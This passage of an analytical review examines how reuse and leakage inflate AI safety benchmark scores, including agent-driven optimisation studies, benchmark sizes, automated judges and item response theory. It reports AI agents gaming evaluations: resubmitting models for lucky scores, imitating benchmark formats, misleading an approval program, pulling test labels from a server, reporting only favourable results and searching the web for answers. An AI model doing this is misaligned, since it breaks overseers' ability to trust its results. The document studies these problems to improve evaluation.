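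At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the held-out score. The agents had mostly trained their models on the validation data, which is leakage, so this rate is weak evidence of how often agents overfit when they see only scores. In the ordinary runs, where agents saw only scores, validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight tasks.

Fresh agents given messages of up to 128 tokens failed to match the validation score at all 38 checkpoints where the original agents had exploited the data, but at only 6 of the other 64. A developer could use this as a check, because a result that a new agent can't reproduce from a short description may depend on the test items. Catching 38 out of 38 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 7.6 percent, or higher if checkpoints from the same run tend to behave alike. The original agents also exploited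 the data openly, so subtler overfitting might be harder to catch.

### From image benchmarks to safety sets

The evidence is strongest for rankings. If a developer tested two models in the same way and claims only that the newer one is safer, the replications give some reason to trust a large difference. But many safety claims concern an absolute rate, and a preserved ranking does little to support those. The best CIFAR-10 model kept first place on the new images while its error rate rose from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. A claim that it errs less than 2 percent of the time would have been false, whether dataset shift or overfitting caused the rise.

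Even the mild reuse in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment could matter on a small set. The average inflation was roughly half to one times the run-to-run standard deviation. If the same ratio holds for a 200-item safety test and a true failure rate of 5 percent, the developer would report about 3.5 to 4.2 percent. That error is much smaller than worst-case theory allows, but it could decide whether a model passes a 4 percent limit. This estimate is an extrapolation, because none of the benchmarks measured safety, and on all of them except CIFAR-10 every design failed on more than a tenth of the items on average.

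When failures are rare, a model can easily get a perfect score by chance. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of passing all 200 items. If a developer tests 30 such versions and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 99 percent. If all the versions fail on exactly the same items, the chance stays at 13 percent. Similarity between versions therefore protects against chance perfect scores only to the extent that the versions share their failures.

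Overall agreement between the versions is very weak evidence about this. Two models that each fail 1 percent of the time, independently, would agree on 98 percent of items. With the correlation of 0.6 found among ImageNet models, they would agree on 99.2 percent. On 200 items, they would disagree about four times in the first case and fewer than two in the second, a difference too small to measure reliably. A developer can't assume that the explanation for ImageNet also holds for a refusal test just because successive versions give nearly identical results.

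Safety developers also tend to get much more feedback than the contestants and agents in these studies. The reassuring results come from benchmarks with one main score, whereas a safety report has many sub-scores. Allouah and Duchi warn that good experience with single-score leaderboards may not carry over. Developers also read transcripts of failed tests. If they then write similar training examples, information about the test items reaches the model, as it did when Bertran's agents could read the validation data. An agent assigned to improve a safety score could do this far more often.

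A developer can measure the inflation on its own set by writing twice as many items as it needs and randomly setting half aside before development begins. The reserved half provides fresh items from exactly the same source, which Recht and colleagues lacked. But small sets make the comparison imprecise. With 200 items in each half and a true failure rate of 5 percent, chance alone produces a difference of 2 percentage points or more between the halves about 40 percent of the time. The developer would need about 1,500 items in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that reuse has made a 5 percent failure rate look like 3 percent.

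## Experiments in which AI agents optimise against safety benchmarks

AI agents can optimise against a test set far more intensively than people do. In two days, a team of agents can train and score 200 versions of a model, and each agent can read all the earlier scores before deciding what to try next. If reuse ruins small safety benchmarks in practice, experiments with agents should show it early. Bertran's agents worked on ordinary machine-learning tasks, but two Anthropic studies in 2026 gave agents problems from alignment research, the study of how to make models behave as their developers intend.

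In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents optimised a score called performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as a model trained on correct labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents started from a baseline that humans had tuned on a chat dataset and reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperform human researchers. But the agents were optimising this score, so a result of 0.97 can't by itself establish that their methods would work on other data.

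### Ten failures and about 1,600 attempts

The August study is more informative about reuse because it checked the optimised scores against other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, one failure at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any outcome, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model and returned an exact score for each benchmark. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure.

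For each failure, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They knew the names but never saw the test items. The measure of success on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 50 to 70 percent has closed 40 percent of the gap to 100 percent. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method gets zero if there is any benchmark it does not improve.

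| Failure | Optimised benchmarks | Withheld benchmark | Gap closed on the optimised benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Questions that reveal what earns a reward; tampering with a grading rubric | Text-adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | 96% |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection; two parts of Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
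| Jailbreaks | HarmBench; JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Social bias | Reference letters; professional biographies; racial stereotypes | Two-person scenes with new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde; PrivaCI-Bench; PrivacyLens | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench | 57% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI; InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth; LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
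| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench; stated confidence; AbstentionBench | Science questions (SciQ) | 39% |
| Sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) | SycophancyEval; ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |

The benchmarks had about 200 test items on average and at least 25. A score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points with 200 items and about 20 points with 25.

Chen and colleagues write that an agent "never sees benchmark test examples, so it cannot overfit a benchmark". Hiding the items prevents memorisation, but choosing the method with the highest score can still favour a lucky one. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each raises a model from 50 to 70 percent on three benchmarks of 200 items. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring method will appear to close about 50 percent of the gap, when the true figure is 40. If their errors have the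 correlation of 0.6 found among ImageNet models, it will appear to close about 46 percent. The agents' methods differed in quality, so the real inflation was probably smaller. It can't explain the 82 percent on deception, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 26 percent on sycophancy. When comparing agents with humans, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the result upwards.

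### A check that allows a 12-point loss

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the study also tested general ability. It used 300 questions from MMLU (college-level knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following instructions). A method was rejected if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any of these sets fell entirely below the original model's.

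With so few items, the intervals stop overlapping only when accuracy drops by roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that all ten winning methods passed, even though their IFEval scores fell. The drop was 9.5 to 12 points for the winning methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K.

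As with AISI's two Mythos checkpoints, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. At 70 percent accuracy on 200 prompts, a drop of about 9 points would be significant in a direct comparison of the two scores, and the item-by-item comparison that Miller recommends would usually detect smaller drops. The check also reused the same 700 items for every method, so some of the methods that passed were lucky, and their true losses may be somewhat larger than measured.

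Descriptions of this result differ. The PDF's abstract says the methods work "while preserving general capability". On Anthropic's research blog, Chen and colleagues say "largely preserving", and Anthropic's shorter announcement says "without degrading capabilities". The blog's wording fits the IFEval results best. It is probably also the latest, because the caption of the blog's first figure still has the stronger claim, so someone may have corrected the summary and missed the caption. The data support a narrower claim, that no winning method caused a collapse on these three tests.

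### What carried over to the withheld benchmarks

For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. It had to involve the same mechanism as the optimised benchmarks but come from a different domain or use fresh scenarios. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the optimised benchmarks beat the untrained model on the withheld one.

The researchers also applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and found that the gains on the withheld benchmarks persisted. They had to run the agents' method again on each new model, so a high score that came from luck in one training run would not carry over. The result resembles Bertran's finding that a fresh agent could usually reproduce a good model from a short description.

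The strength of the evidence from a withheld benchmark depends on how closely it resembles the optimised ones. For power seeking, the withheld benchmark was a set of other games from the same collection, and for privacy it was another part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. Because their items are close to fresh items from the same source, such tests are good at revealing overfitting to the evaluation set but give little information about dataset shift. InjecAgent is a harder test of a fix for prompt injection because it makes the model act as an agent with tools, which the optimised benchmarks did not.

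Even a distant benchmark leaves out failures that arise through a different mechanism. MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism and deliberately kept it out of the withheld test, so passing DeceptionBench supports no claim about lying on instruction. Scoring better than an untrained model shows only that some of the improvement carried over, and the 82 percent figure for deception still applies only to the optimised benchmarks.

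### One benchmark at a time

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise for a single benchmark. A team working only on Open-Prompt-Injection closed 70.9 percent of the gap there. On the two Tensor Trust tests, which this team had not optimised for, the same method made the model worse on one (−11.9 percent of the gap closed) and barely changed the other (2.0 percent).

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, giving each team a different benchmark to optimise. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69 percent of the gap on HarmBench, 24 percent on JailbreakBench and 79 percent on StrongREJECT. When the researchers scored each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimised, the average change was within 3 points of zero for every team.

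These failures to generalise could be due to overfitting to the test items or to dataset shift. In the case of dataset shift, a method may protect a model against the attacks in Open-Prompt-Injection, including new ones of the same type, but do nothing against other attacks. Only tests on fresh items from the optimised benchmark could distinguish between the two explanations. Both are equally bad for a safety claim about all prompt injections.

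The single-benchmark results bear on a disagreement about how far developers can trust automated alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that it can produce convincing results with critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is aligned. They expect this mainly on tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues consider their own task comparatively safe to automate because they judge fixes with an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person. But the team that optimised against Open-Prompt-Injection also had an objective benchmark, and its score was very misleading about the method. The researchers discovered this because other prompt-injection benchmarks existed, and they would have had no such warning for a new failure with only one benchmark.

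### Audits with invented conversations

The most independent check in the study was Petri, an open-source tool that shares no scenarios with the benchmarks. One model generates a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used for both roles. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length (one, three and five turns). The result still depends on how Sonnet 4.6 tests for deception, so it omits any failure that the model's scenarios don't elicit or that it doesn't detect as judge.

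For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking, with 100 conversations for each method.

| Failure | Untrained model | Near the bottom of the ranking | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The winner was no safer than a mid-ranked method on deception, with margins of about 0.6 on both ratings, and only slightly safer on prompt injection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop providing useful information beyond a certain point, that small models may be unable to get much safer, or that the improvement may continue too slowly for this experiment to detect. Selection could also explain the results, since the top-ranked methods owe part of their position to luck. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to decide between these explanations.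 Still, these audits give little support for treating the last few points of a benchmark score as extra safety.

### When a withheld test stops being withheld

A withheld benchmark is no longer an independent test once someone uses it to make a choice. For the audits and the larger models, the researchers took the leading methods for each failure and chose the one that scored best on the withheld benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the withheld benchmark a validation set and left Petri as the test.

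That choice probably inflated the scores only slightly. At least for the seven failures in the human comparison, the researchers chose from the top three methods. If three methods are equally good and score about 70 percent on 200 items, picking the best inflates the score by at most about 3 points on average. If a second round of agents started from the chosen methods, the inflation would grow even if no agent saw a withheld score, because the researchers' choice would have given the agents information about the withheld items.

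Keeping the data secret is also difficult when the benchmark is public. The researchers stored the withheld data under a separate user account that the agents could not read, but copies of StrongREJECT and InjecAgent are available online, and the agents could search the web. The researchers relied on a monitor to reject code that used benchmark data. An agent that reads papers about jailbreaks may also learn what StrongREJECT tests without copying any of its items. Because the study names its withheld benchmarks, later agents can find out which ones to expect.

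In another part of the study, agents optimised directly for Petri scores. Twelve agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B on ten safety dimensions at once, and twelve more did the same for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each submission went through 548 adversarial conversations. A model was rejected if it refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original, became incoherent, showed more signs of recognising the test, or got significantly worse on any dimension.

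Those rules changed which submission won on the 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission had an overall score of 48.0 but failed the refusal rule, and the best accepted submission scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 refused too much. The lower end of the accepted winner's confidence interval for excessive refusal was 1.024, and the limit was also 1.024. The winner on the larger model passed by 0.001. When agents optimise a score subject to a limit on another measure, the winner is likely to be close to that limit, where passing depends on measurement error. Both winners might fail on a fresh set of conversations.

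The researchers also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours and more than fifty attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The Petri score also guided this search, so the 65 percent is a selected best result. To use it in a safety claim, Anthropic would need an audit that was not used in the search.

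### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers trained a model three times with each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). Because five agents worked in parallel, that is about 32 hours of agent time.

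Anthropic's example of the result is deception, where agents closed 85 percent of the gap and humans closed 20 percent. The agents' figure averages only the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six ideas. Anthropic puts Claude's best method 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal.

The people also never saw a score for their ideas and could not revise them. This was a serious handicap because the scores were combined with a geometric mean, so an idea that greatly improved two benchmarks but did not improve the third would get zero. An agent could see which benchmark was lowering its score and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It shows that many attempts with feedback beat one attempt without it, but not how people would do with 150 attempts.

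### Lucky re-runs and other cheating

After the runs, a monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and found cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and eight tried to mislead the program that approved each method (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one attempt reached the top three of a ranking, through a lucky re-run, and none became a reported method.

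Banning re-runs stops agents from deliberately resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score, but luck can still inflate the winning score. An agent that submits 20 different methods with no real effect has about as good a chance of a lucky score as one that submits the same model 20 times, and it breaks no rule.

The 2.4 percent also includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor's sensitivity is unknown. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. It also reports recently learning that Claude can cheat by taking test labels from a remote server and by reporting only favourable results. People can miss cheating too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact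 in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that one agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric.

A reader's comment on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* proposes that agents submit written instructions, which a separate agent carries out for scoring. The commenter had more than once seen agents seek out lucky scores. A fresh implementation would remove luck specific to one trained model, but an agent that may resubmit its instructions can still keep trying until it gets a lucky score. The final score would have to come from one new implementation, tested after the search ends and on items the search never used.

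## Surveys and audits of safety benchmarks, including leakage

Anthropic's agents worked on public benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which many other developers use. Reviewers have found problems in these benchmarks that would exist even if every developer ran them only once.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched conference proceedings and preprints for papers that mention "benchmark" along with terms such as safety, bias or privacy. They coded the benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new practices, which happened after 160 benchmarks, and coded another 50 to make sure. A second researcher checked each result.

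| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty in some form | 198 | 94% |
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only known risks with predefined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Reports mainly or only a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes levels of harm | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

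Coding until nothing new turns up is a good way to find the range of practices, but it doesn't produce a random sample. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as rough trends. The 94 percent figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of these benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty in a disclaimer and only some report error bars.

A pass rate doesn't account for how often users make each kind of request. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku looked about equally safe in two categories, refusing 81 percent of requests for sexual content and 85 percent of requests involving violence or extremism. But requests for sexual content were over seven times as common in WildChat, so the estimated failures per million queries are about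 11,500 for sexual content and 1,200 for violence or extremism. (The paper's main text attaches these results to the wrong categories. The figures here follow the appendix, which matches the arithmetic.) The estimates assume that users' requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, which nobody has checked.

### How many items the common sets have

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that public sets of harmful requests typically have 100 to 500 prompts. The table combines its counts with those from two later studies, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026). The last column applies the exact bound for a clean score, assuming the items are independent and the set is used only once.

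| Benchmark | Items | Upper bound on the failure rate after a clean score |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | 0.01% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 0.05% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 250 | 1.2% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 100 | 3.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 3.0% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 50 | 5.8% |

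Researchers often use only part of an evaluation set. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, many with little or no explanation of how those prompts were chosen. Many prompts are also near-copies of each other, which lowers the effective sample size. HarmfulQA has 1,920 prompts, but about 20 of them have the form "How can I use cultural studies to [do something harmful]?"

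Studies that use the same benchmark may test models on different items and under different conditions. Beyer and colleagues used the first 100 HarmBench prompts in one experiment and the 300 that don't concern copyright in another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept 296. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, Stanford's HELM leaderboard puts all 400 requests to the model directly, whereas the original benchmark wraps them in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different program to judge the replies. A model that refuses every direct request may still comply when the request is wrapped in an attack, so a HarmBench score from HELM can't support a claim about jailbreaks.

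Small sets are practical because some attacks take a lot of compute. GCG, a standard attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request, runs the target model 256,000 times for each prompt at its default settings. Attacking one model with all 400 HarmBench prompts would take about 100 million runs. Beyer and colleagues want larger sets but accept that 50 prompts can be enough to show that an attack works when its effect is large. Showing that a defence works usually takes more prompts, because the claim is about a low failure rate.

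### The programs that judge the answers

Most benchmarks use an automated judge, often another language model, to classify replies as harmful or harmless. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.3 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. Attack success rates were higher with the HarmBench judge than with the StrongREJECT judge, by up to 25 percentage points for individual attacks and up to 24 for individual models. The gap varied by model, so the choice of judge affects comparisons between models.

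A biased judge can create a difference between two models. OpenAI had claimed that its o1 model improved on rival models in two ways, by refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the published chart and tested the differences. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.)

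| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled harmful requests safely, automated judge (StrongREJECT) | 88% | 79% | 0.004 |
| The same, after human checking | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Answered harmless requests (XSTest) | 93% | 89% | 0.12 |

The automated judge had marked many of Claude's safe replies as harmful, but far fewer of o1's. When humans judge the replies instead, neither difference is statistically significant. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall finding sound, but only because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal sets, which outsiders can't examine.

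Judges' errors add up when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of safe replies as harmful, and an attack counts as successful if any of 250 replies is marked harmful. If the errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on 92 percent of prompts even if the model never complied. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. Yu and colleagues checked fewer for their own demonstration benchmark on adolescent mental health. They sampled 30 items, and the judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77 percent of them. If that was 23 of 30, the exact 95 percent confidence interval is 58 to 90 percent.

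Large sets have the same problem. Shaik and colleagues ran five benchmark suites on 26 small language models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, and collected 715,312 judged replies. Each reply scored 1 if safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if ambiguous, which included gibberish and irrelevant text. Ambiguous verdicts dominated, especially on long, complicated prompts. The problem was clearest in AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench, which have thousands of items each.

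A model that produces only gibberish scores 0.5 under this rule, the same as one that refuses half the requests and fully complies with the rest. The gibberish model's score rises to 1 if the analyst counts ambiguous replies as safe and falls to 0 if the analyst counts them as harmful, while the other model's score stays at 0.5. Shaik and colleagues found that reasonable choices of this kind substantially changed the rankings even though the replies stayed the same. They didn't have people label the ambiguous replies, so they can't say which ranking is right. The problem is probably much smaller for the largest models, which rarely write gibberish.

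### Ten questions instead of four hundred

Both Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues used item response theory to shorten safety benchmarks. Exam designers developed this theory to compare people who answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones:

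P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If an item has a = 2 and b = 1, a model with an ability of 0 answers it safely 12 percent of the time, a model with an ability of 1 does so 50 percent of the time, and a model with an ability of 2 does so 88 percent of the time. The information an answer gives about the model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe answer. This is 1 for the model with an ability of 1, but only 0.07 for a model with an ability of 3, which almost always answers safely.

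An adaptive test starts with an estimate of the model's ability, picks the most informative item for that ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. Ten answers can predict the result on hundreds of items because the method uses many earlier models' results on all of those items, so the answers only have to place the new model among the earlier ones.

Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the shortest adaptive test that ranked ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The last column gives the better of two random baselines with the same number of items.

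| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 at 3,000 | 0.97 |

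In one study, adaptive selection gave no advantage over random selection on HarmBench and did worse on SafetyBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, using 192 models and eight benchmarks, found that ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones on HarmBench and two other benchmarks. That advantage shrank quickly as tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection predicted the score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models, items and measures of success.

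Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped only 188 items from a suite of 5,255 safety questions, for lack of answers or because every model got the same result. The other 96 percent separate at least some models, though a few do it much better than the rest. Press reports that hardly any safety questions are useful are based on this study. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), for example, reports in Italian that less than 2 percent of the questions really distinguish the models, but the paper's "under 2%" is the combined length of three 25-item tests as a share of the whole suite.

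The three tests exist because the benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain 77 percent of the differences between models. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusals of harmless requests. A developer can therefore raise a model's average score across several refusal benchmarks by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

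### What the short tests give up

Short tests are good at ranking models, but safety claims are usually about failures. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and a six-item test can cover at most six of them. A dangerous weakness in one of the other 308 would not change a model's rank. The method also discards items that every earlier model passed, since they don't help distinguish between models, but a new model's failure on such an item would be a serious warning.

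The predictions are too imprecise to support claims about rare failures. The three 25-item tests had typical errors of 4.1 to 6.5 percentage points on new models. If the refusal test predicts a score of 97 percent, the true failure rate could plausibly be 8 percent instead of 3 percent.

The error grows when developers reuse a test to choose among versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests 30 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If the refusal test's error of 4.7 points is independent for each version, the winner will look about 10 points better than it is. On the full 400 items of HarmBench, with a pass rate of 90 percent, it would look about 3 points better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, as they do among ImageNet models, the inflation falls to about 6 points on the refusal test and 2 on HarmBench.

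Training directly on the items does even more damage. If training happens to correct a model's answers to three HarmBench items, its score on the full set rises by less than one point, but the share of items it passes on a fixed ten-item test containing those three rises by 30 points. Adaptive selection offers little protection, because the procedure of Spagliardi and colleagues starts every model with the same guess and therefore the same first item, and successive versions of one model will mostly get the same later items too.

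Choosing the most discriminating items overfits to the models used to choose them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half and tested them on the other. The items kept only 38 percent of their apparent discrimination on HarmBench and 28 percent on AdvBench. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 76 and 68 percent, respectively. The correction can't ensure that the items will work on future models, and neither research group claims that they will.

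Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest short tests for comparing training methods and checking versions during development, when adaptive reuse is heaviest. They also publish the items. The short tests reduce testing by about 97 percent or more on several benchmarks, and one run every day may catch faults earlier than a long test run only before release. But a developer who can run only 50 items could draw a new random 50 from a large pool each time, with little loss of accuracy, and spread the reuse over the whole pool.

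### How test items leak

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the leakage they found in scientific papers by cause. Their categories apply to safety tests with some changes.

| Cause | Example in science | Equivalent in a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data overlap | The same patient's record appears in both | Test items, near-duplicates or known failures enter training |
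| The model uses information it should not have | Predicting high blood pressure from a prescription for blood-pressure drugs | An agent finds the answers online or in its working files |
| Test data do not represent the question of interest | Training on later data to "predict" earlier events | Items that differ from real use, or that describe events the model already knows about |

Much of the bottom row is dataset shift.

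Public benchmarks can enter training data through the web, and most safety benchmarks use fixed data, so leaked items remain in the test. Near-duplicates of test items in the training data have the same effect. JailbreakBench overlaps with AdvBench, so a developer who trains on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench has trained on part of the test.

Training on known failures distorts the score far more than a random leak of the same size. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 400 harmful requests, or 5 percent. If 20 random requests leak and the model learns to refuse them, its failure rate on the set drops to about 4.75 percent. If the developer instead trains on the 20 requests the model complied with, the failure rate drops to zero, even though the model may be no safer on new requests. A careless reader would then conclude that the true rate is below 0.75 percent.

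Knowledge of the test method can also leak. The GCG attack searches for text that makes a model begin its reply with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". R2D2, a defended model, was trained against GCG and resists other attacks that aim for the same phrase fairly well. Beyer and colleagues note that it remains vulnerable to PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request and relies much less on that phrase. They also measured how likely 25 models were to begin with "Sure" when asked for a harmless blog post about programming. Many safety-trained versions were extremely unlikely to do so, probably because their training data contained similar phrases. Such a model can look robust simply because it has learned to avoid the words the attack tries to produce.

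Agents can also find answers during the test. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed cases of this in 2025. Scale AI, a company that tests models, found models searching the web for answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15 percent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating attempts in AISI's cyber evaluations. NIST counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose as cheating, even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the score no longer measures the intended skill.

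### Two faults in one benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for agents to repair, had several of these flaws. NIST describes agents that searched a project's version history and found information about later states of the code. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set.

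Leakage raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so the size of the net error is unknown. Faulty tests are more worrying for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because they can make a capable model appear to fall below a danger level. OpenAI also chose to audit problems that models usually fail, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong answers.

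### What can detect a leak

A canary string is a long random code placed in every file of a benchmark so that model developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. Outsiders can also give a model the first part of the code and ask for the rest. The chance of guessing even eight hexadecimal characters is about one in 4 billion, so a correct answer is nearly conclusive evidence that the model saw the code somewhere, though possibly in a paper that quotes the code without the benchmark items. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model did not see the items, because someone may have copied them without the code, or the model may have seen the code too rarely to memorise it.

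Duplicate searches compare test items directly with the training data. Searching for long runs of identical words takes little compute and finds exact copies, but it misses translations and paraphrases. Comparing meanings finds more of those, but it also flags many pairs that only share a topic, and it requires a threshold for how similar two items must be to count as duplicates. Usually only the developer can run these searches, because outsiders don't have the training data. But anyone can compare two public benchmarks before using one for training and the other for testing.

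Neither method detects answers that an agent looks up during a test. Evaluators can find these by reading the transcripts or rerunning the test without internet access. NIST also describes a more direct check by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who altered common benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass and any pass was a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

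A model's pattern of answers may also reveal a leak. Passing hard items while failing easy ones is suspicious, and item response theory can measure how improbable a model's answers are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models that they had told to act with extreme caution during a test. At a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models, the method caught 90 percent of runs in which the caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, but only 35 percent of runs in which it applied to every item. They did not test the method on leaked items, but by the same logic it might detect a leak of part of a benchmark and would probably miss a leak of the whole, because a model that has memorised every item looks like a very safe one.

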